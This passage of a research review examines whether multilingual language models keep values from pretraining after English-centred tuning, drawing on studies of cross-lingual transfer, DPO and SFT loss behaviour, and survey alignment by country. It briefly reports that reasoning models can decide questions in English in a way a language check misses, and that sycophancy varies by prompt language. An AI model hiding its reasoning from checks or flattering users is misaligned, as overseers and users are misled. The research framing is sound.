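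Research outside values is similarly divided. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models reuse grammatical mechanisms between structurally similar languages, and that the amount of data has little effect. But grammar is where one would most expect structure to matter, and a view on abortion doesn't depend on word order. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) predicted how much pretraining in one language helps another. Predictions using language features had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured results, against 0.62 for a control without them, but with 24 languages the difference was not statistically significant. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) summarises earlier studies of predictors,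 which found no single feature that was reliable across tasks.

The effect of having more training data is hard to separate from the effect of being similar to English, because the languages with the most web text are mainly European. Pretraining models on controlled amounts of two languages makes these effects easier to separate.

#### Shared internal directions

The explanation that transfer depends on shared units or directions has the strongest experimental support, at least for toxicity in mGPT. It is compatible with the other two, since plenty of data and a close relationship to English could both plausibly lead a model to represent a language similarly to English.

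Internal similarity to English has not consistently predicted how well preference tuning transfers. Li and colleagues found that greater similarity went with stronger transfer in all four models for which they report the relationship. In another team's tests of newer models, the relationship was strong only in base Gemma and was reversed in Aya Expanse. Different measures may explain some of the conflict. One team used retrieval accuracy and the percentage drop in toxicity, while the other used average similarity and the drop in points.

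Shared directions may also cover only part of what users would call values. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) extracted one direction that improves transfer from English and another that makes answers fit the local culture. In the deeper layers the two were close to perpendicular, so pushing along one hardly affects the other. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this mainly shows that the two are unconnected. Even so, English tuning could change a model's tone in Hindi without changing what it writes about marriage or the care of parents.

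#### Answering in the wrong language

When a model detoxified in English answers a Hindi or Korean prompt in English, its reply should be less toxic than one in the prompt's language. Such replies would make transfer look stronger, so they can't explain why toxicity fell least in Hindi and Korean. On other measures, replying in English can make transfer look weaker, as it did for Hindi in the animal-compassion study.

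Models that reason before they answer can switch languages less visibly. When Lee and colleagues did not restrict the language of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, it reasoned in the user's language less than 1% of the time for most of the tested languages other than English and Chinese. Such a model can decide a moral question in English and write only the answer in Korean. Values tuned in English could then affect the Korean answer through the English reasoning, even if the model represents the two languages quite differently. Checking the language of the final answer would not reveal the switch.

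## What tuning leaves of the values learned in pretraining

When a released chat model takes one position in English and another in Hindi, a common explanation is that the model learned different attitudes from Hindi and English text in pretraining, and that later tuning, mostly in English, changed the Hindi answers less. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the first part of this, that a model prompted in a given language probably relies more on the evidence and framings common in the training text in that language. It infers this from the answers of finished models, which can't show at what stage of training a stance arose.

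The full argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model different associations in different languages, and so different stances.
2. Tuning changes some of those stances and leaves others.
3. English tuning reaches other languages incompletely.

The conclusion is that older values persist in the other languages, but a model can keep most of an old stance even when the gap between languages is new. Suppose a base model supports expanding welfare with probability 0.30 in both English and Hindi, and English tuning raises this to 0.70 in English and 0.40 in Hindi. The Hindi answers stay close to their old stance, but the two languages now differ where they didn't before. If tuning instead moves both languages equally, any old gap survives in full even though both stances have changed. A gap in a released model is therefore not enough to establish the first premise or the third.

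### Does pretraining tie values to languages?

Comparing existing models can't settle this, because they differ in training data, size and much else at once. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) removed most of those differences by training 40 small models from scratch. All have 310 million parameters and the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some were trained only on English, and the rest on English plus one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

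The researchers measured where English concepts fall on 50 scales, such as individual to collective or sacred to secular. Their opening example is "wedding dress", which a bilingual model might place elsewhere on the scale from red to white than an English-only model does. For model A, let x_A(w) be the internal state for concept w, and let u_A be an arrow of length 1 that points from one end of the scale to the other. The dot product of the two is the concept's position on the scale. The disagreement between models A and B is

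D = average over 1,000 concepts of | x_A(w) · u_A − x_B(w) · u_B |

Two English-only models also differ somewhat if their training starts from different random numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted this difference, so a result above zero means the second language had a larger effect than chance.

A bilingual model can't match an English-only one on both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so the models were compared both ways. With equal English, the median excess was 0.16 when the two models read the same English documents and 0.18 when they read different ones. With equal total training, the medians were 0.53 and 0.32, respectively. The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, though the uncertainty was large for some languages.

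It's hard to judge how large this effect is. On another measure, which compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbors, the average excess was only 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The second language also isn't the only difference in each comparison, since the bilingual model either trained for twice as long or read half as much English. Comparing an English-only model halfway through training with the same model at the end would show how much of the effect comes from longer training. Each bilingual condition had only one random seed, so the direction a particular language moved a concept may be partly due to chance.

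The experiment measures how a model represents English concepts internally, not the stances it takes in its answers. It supports the idea that text in different languages carries different associations. But it found those associations in the model's English, which complicates a simple version of the first premise. If learning Chinese changes how a model represents English concepts, the model does not have a separate set of values for each language.

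Studies have found that pretrained models answer survey questions differently in different languages, but the differences don't match those between populations. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) found no statistically significant match between models' answers and human surveys. Answers from two of its models, mBERT and XLM, correlated poorly with each other, even though the models share an architecture and were both trained on Wikipedia. Choenni and colleagues also found that mT5's answers before further training correlated poorly with survey answers from the countries concerned. If tuning does leave something from pretraining in a model's Hindi answers, it may be an accident of training rather than the values of Hindi speakers.

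Farid and colleagues' work suggests another limit. In their open models, changing the language changed the moral judgments and the training texts associated with the models' reasoning, but the abstract moral ideas the models applied did not become correspondingly specific to each language. A model may therefore reach different verdicts in Arabic and English while applying much the same principles, although tuning could have helped to make those principles alike.

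### What tuning reshapes

The second premise has better evidence, nearly all of it in English. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they extracted a direction from about 200 short scenarios, using a difference of means. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

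In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labelled posts lay further along the matching direction. The weakest separations were only slightly better than guessing, but the models had evidently learned to distinguish these kinds of moral content before any tuning.

Tuning had different effects in different model families. On a standardised scale where the base models scored between 0.16 and 0.71, it raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama 3.1 70B, the separation changed by no more than 0.14. The researchers made each comparison at the layer where the base model did best. This puts the tuned model at a slight disadvantage, which may explain some of the falls but not the rises.

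Yu and colleagues also pushed the models along these directions and measured the effect on a moral questionnaire. The effect was more than three times as strong in tuned Llama 3.1 8B as in its base version, while in the Qwen models tuning made it two to four times weaker. A moral distinction from pretraining can survive tuning even when its influence on answers changes a lot. However, a model can recognise that a text is about authority without taking a stance on authority.

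*Whose Norms?* (2026) comes closer to measuring stances, since it tested whether models put a culture's norms or a person's own preferences first. Tuning moved Llama furthest towards allowing the personal preference and moved Qwen slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm. If the result depends this much on the developer's recipe, a general rule about which pretrained values survive seems unlikely.

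#### Which stage sets the stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the change in the values models expressed, and the training data explains the direction. They classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral, and those trained on Alpaca became more supportive. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, so the new neutrality came partly from another company's tuning.

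To find out what preference tuning can do with a clear signal, they built pairs for 9,453 prompts. A Qwen model wrote one response supporting a value and one opposing it, and the researchers labelled either the supporting or the opposing response as preferred. The table shows how the probability of supporting immigration changed in the smallest Llama when the preferred responses were supportive:

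| Method | Change in support |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO without a starting model in its loss | +15 points |
| DPO | +53 points |

After SFT, the model rarely opposed immigration. When the preferred responses did, DPO shifted the model partway toward opposition, but not enough to make that its main stance. PPO again changed almost nothing. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

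These results show how firmly a stance set by SFT can hold, but not how much of that stance came from pretraining, which the researchers leave to future work.

#### Why balanced preferences leave an old one in place

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly whether later training removes an existing preference. They used American survey questions on which two groups give different majority answers, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, training each copy on a different mixture of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. Among the copies' answers that matched either group's majority answer, the share that agreed with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the copies. They then trained each copy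 again on each of the 11 mixtures.

A second round of SFT brought every copy to an even split when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they started. DPO brought strongly partisan copies back to an even split only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the other side. With GRPO, some copies could not reach an even split on any mixture.

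The formulas for the two losses predict this contrast. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of the preference pairs favors A. Let the odds of A be its probability divided by that of B. The average DPO loss is lowest when

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With balanced data, p is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1, so the best the model can do is keep its old odds. The SFT loss does not refer to the starting model at all. If a share p of the example answers is A, it is lowest when

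new odds = p / (1 − p)

For balanced data this is 1, whatever the model preferred before.

Suppose a model supports expanding welfare with probability 0.30 in English and 0.50 in Hindi, and developers tune it in both languages on data that favors expansion 75% of the time. At its optimum, SFT would bring both languages to 0.75. DPO with β = 1, also at its optimum, would triple the odds in each language, giving 0.56 in English and 0.75 in Hindi, so the gap in log-odds would not change. Preference tuning can therefore preserve a pretrained difference even when developers supply the same data in every language. Real training stops short of these optima, and English-only data affects Hindi indirectly, so the formulas indicate only a tendency.

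An older preference may also survive without showing in a model's answers to ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training and trained them further on Republican answers. Although the models had given similar answers before this further training, it flipped 83% of the relevant answers in those that had leaned Republican after the first stage, compared with 28% in those that had leaned Democratic from the start. The older preference may not explain this difference, since the Democratic leaning may simply have been weaker in the first group.

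The preferences in this experiment came from SFT on multiple-choice answers rather than from pretraining, so it is only an analogy for pretrained values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that conventional tuning fails to overwrite models' ingrained preferences. The survey covers 106 models, but its main illustration is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeat the same wrong answers when asked to predict emojis. This repetition is evidence of a stable habit, but the habit could come from any stage of training.

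Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some values from the base models they are built on, so tuning can also pass on values learned in pretraining.

### Base and tuned models on the same questions

English tuning against toxicity worked less well in Hindi and Korean than in Spanish, which supports the third premise. The evidence on political stances contradicts it, at least for five Western European languages. Testing the residue argument requires comparing one model before and after tuning, on the same value questions, in several languages. The two closest studies compare many countries but use value questions only in English.

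#### Opinions from seven countries

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) started from the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and tested four chat models that developers had built on them, as well as the public intermediate versions. They gave the models 245 survey questions and measured how closely the models' answer probabilities matched the answers of people in seven countries.

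The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to Americans than to people in three other countries, in percentage points of similarity:

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models were also closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before tuning, and closer to American opinion afterward. The comparison with Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Part of the shift may occur because tuned models give more decided answers, whereas a base model that spreads its probability evenly over the options resembles every country about equally.

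In the same study, tuning apparently didn't change how one chat model, Starling, ranked countries. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and scored 181 countries as answers. The reward model used to train Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2023 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.85. But Starling itself ranked them like the other models built on Mistral rather than like its reward model. The researchers conclude that a model keeps its base preferences on topics that the tuning prompts don't cover.

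That conclusion fits the second premise well, but the measure is weak. The researchers ranked countries by how predictable the completed sentence was to each model. Common country names are more predictable whatever opinion the sentence expresses, and there is little reason to expect tuning to change that.

Ryan and colleagues tested models in nine languages on reading comprehension and question answering. Tuning improved many of the scores, but these tests don't measure whether the opinions models express in those languages changed.

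#### Simulated respondents from twelve countries

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed a larger model through more stages. It tested the versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented series of tuned models, that were built on Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey participant in about 60 words, including age, country, religion and general outlook. The model had to predict that person's answer to one of six questions.

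Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's predictions by the standard deviation of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, and a ratio near 0 means that the model predicts the same answer for nearly everyone in a country. The Western group consists of Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other seven countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

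| Stage | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap opened at SFT, and later stages hardly changed it. *Value Drifts* also found that SFT matters most. Most other tuned models in the study had a similar gap, but in the Qwen 3.5 9B family it was small at every stage, so the base model or the developer's recipe matters too.

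The base model's predictions, shown in the first row, varied more than real answers did and were right 50.3% of the time. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time. Some of the spread lost in SFT was therefore probably noise rather than knowledge of world opinion, and noise that large could also have hidden a gap between the two groups of countries.

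Less variety isn't always a loss either. In one survey question, people rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o predicted 1 for everyone, as did a version of Tulu 3 that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. That is an error in a simulation of Kenyan opinion, but few people would want the earlier range of answers back in a chatbot that gives advice.

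#### Playing a Nigerian and being asked in Hausa

Asking a model in English to play a Nigerian tests how it uses a description of a person, while asking it a question in Hausa without a description tests which stance the language itself brings out. Tuning could weaken the effect of the description without changing the effect of the language, or it could change both. Since English is the main tuning language, a change in English answers about Nigeria is no evidence that tuning changed the model's answers in any Nigerian language.

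No published study seems to have measured the values left from pretraining directly, by asking a base model and its tuned versions the same value questions in several languages. Choenni and colleagues measured values in 13 languages before and after training, but the training consisted of filling gaps in ordinary text. Seawell and colleagues showed that compassion for animals can partly survive in other languages after SFT in English, but that compassion came from extra training, not ordinary pretraining.

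The missing study looks feasible. Researchers could take an open model with published versions from every stage of training and compare the probabilities each version assigns to two opposing completions, which works for both base and tuned models. They would also need a tuning run on English text alone. If the model's Hindi and English responses differed most on the same questions before and after tuning, and in the same direction, that would be good evidence that some values learned in pretraining remained.

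### Other explanations for a gap in a released model

Without such a study, residue is one of several possible causes of a difference between languages. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Was the gap in the base model? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | Yes, in the same direction | The gap persists through every stage |
| Uneven transfer | No, or a smaller one | The gap appears as English answers move |
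| Multilingual tuning data | No | The gap disappears without the non-English data |
| Deliberate localisation | No | The gap is sharp and limited to certain topics |
| Measurement error | Possibly | The gap changes with wording, instructions or scoring |

The best evidence that released models keep some values from pretraining is that different developers' models vary with language in similar ways. *Clash of Languages* had 11 models write arguments for and against each of 14 topics, along with neutral passages, in 16 languages. The position of the neutral passages varied about three times as much between languages as between models. The average pattern of ten models correlated with that of the eleventh at 0.61. Such similar patterns would be unlikely if developers had set local policies independently, but might well arise if the models had learned from much of the same web text. However,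 shared tuning data would also make models alike, and a scoring error that affected, for example, every model's Hindi in the same way would make them appear alike.

Residue from pretraining explains other comparisons less well. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debate website. The American models' values mostly stayed the same when they were questioned in Chinese. They should have moved towards Chinese values if Chinese text had given all four models a separate set of those values. Answers differed more between the two countries' models than between languages. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese ones tended to disagree.

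This could reflect each developer's tuning, or a different balance of languages in pretraining. The national difference also looks larger than it is, because the researchers calculated it only from statements on which the two groups disagreed. They also asked the models to give arguments for and against before answering, which may have made the answers in the two languages more alike. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, by contrast, models responded differently to the same dilemma in different languages, and the preferences depended on the model.

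#### Tuning data that isn't all English

Tuning data that developers describe as English can contain other languages. Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1% of the SFT examples for Tulu 2, which its developers intended to be in English, were in other languages. Most of that text came from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. UltraChat, the SFT data for another of the models, was 99.9% English. A stance in Tulu 2's Korean answers could come from the roughly 23,000 Korean examples in its tuning data. A researcher who assumed the data was all English might wrongly attribute that stance to pretraining.

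Tuning examples can shift a model's political leanings even when they aren't about politics. Liu and colleagues had their politically tuned models answer sets of 5,000 questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired the political leanings of the models that wrote the answers. The experiment used English, but developers often use one model to write tuning data for another, and the same could happen in any language.

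#### Deliberate differences

A developer may want a model to answer differently in different places, because of local law or because users there expect it. Refusals are the clearest sign of this, since a base model has little reason to decline a question. In the audit that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused questions about Vladimir Putin far more often in Russian than in English. A difference that large on one subject looks more like the result of a rule, in the tuning or in a filter around the model, than an effect of pretraining on Russian web text. Smaller differences in tone or emphasis are much harder for outsiders to attribute, and the developer's account of its policies would be better evidence than any pattern in the answers.

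#### Errors that look like values

When a model seems to express different values in different languages, measurement error is the easiest explanation to test and should usually be tested first. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that, in every language tested, including English, models' answers to survey questions varied more when the questions were reworded than human answers did across repeated samples. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that how often models agree with a user depends on the language of the prompt. If a model agrees more readily in Hindi, it will seem more left-wing in Hindi when tested on left-wing statements and more right-wing when tested on right-wing ones.

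Strong recent models also handle questions about values better in some languages than in others. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested this skill, not the models' own stances. With only brief definitions in the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages. A detailed rubric narrowed Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap from 16 points to 11. Claude Opus 4.5 did well in Urdu, but its successor, Opus 4.6, did poorly in Urdu despite being strong overall.

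The effect of the rubric suggests that studies of stance could check whether clearer instructions shrink the gap between a model's Urdu and English answers. If they do, misunderstanding caused some of the gap. If the gap remains after clearer instructions, reversed statements and native speakers' corrections, it is more likely to be a real difference in stance, though it could still come from any stage of training. Researchers need the base model to trace the difference to pretraining, and developers don't release base versions of the leading closed models.
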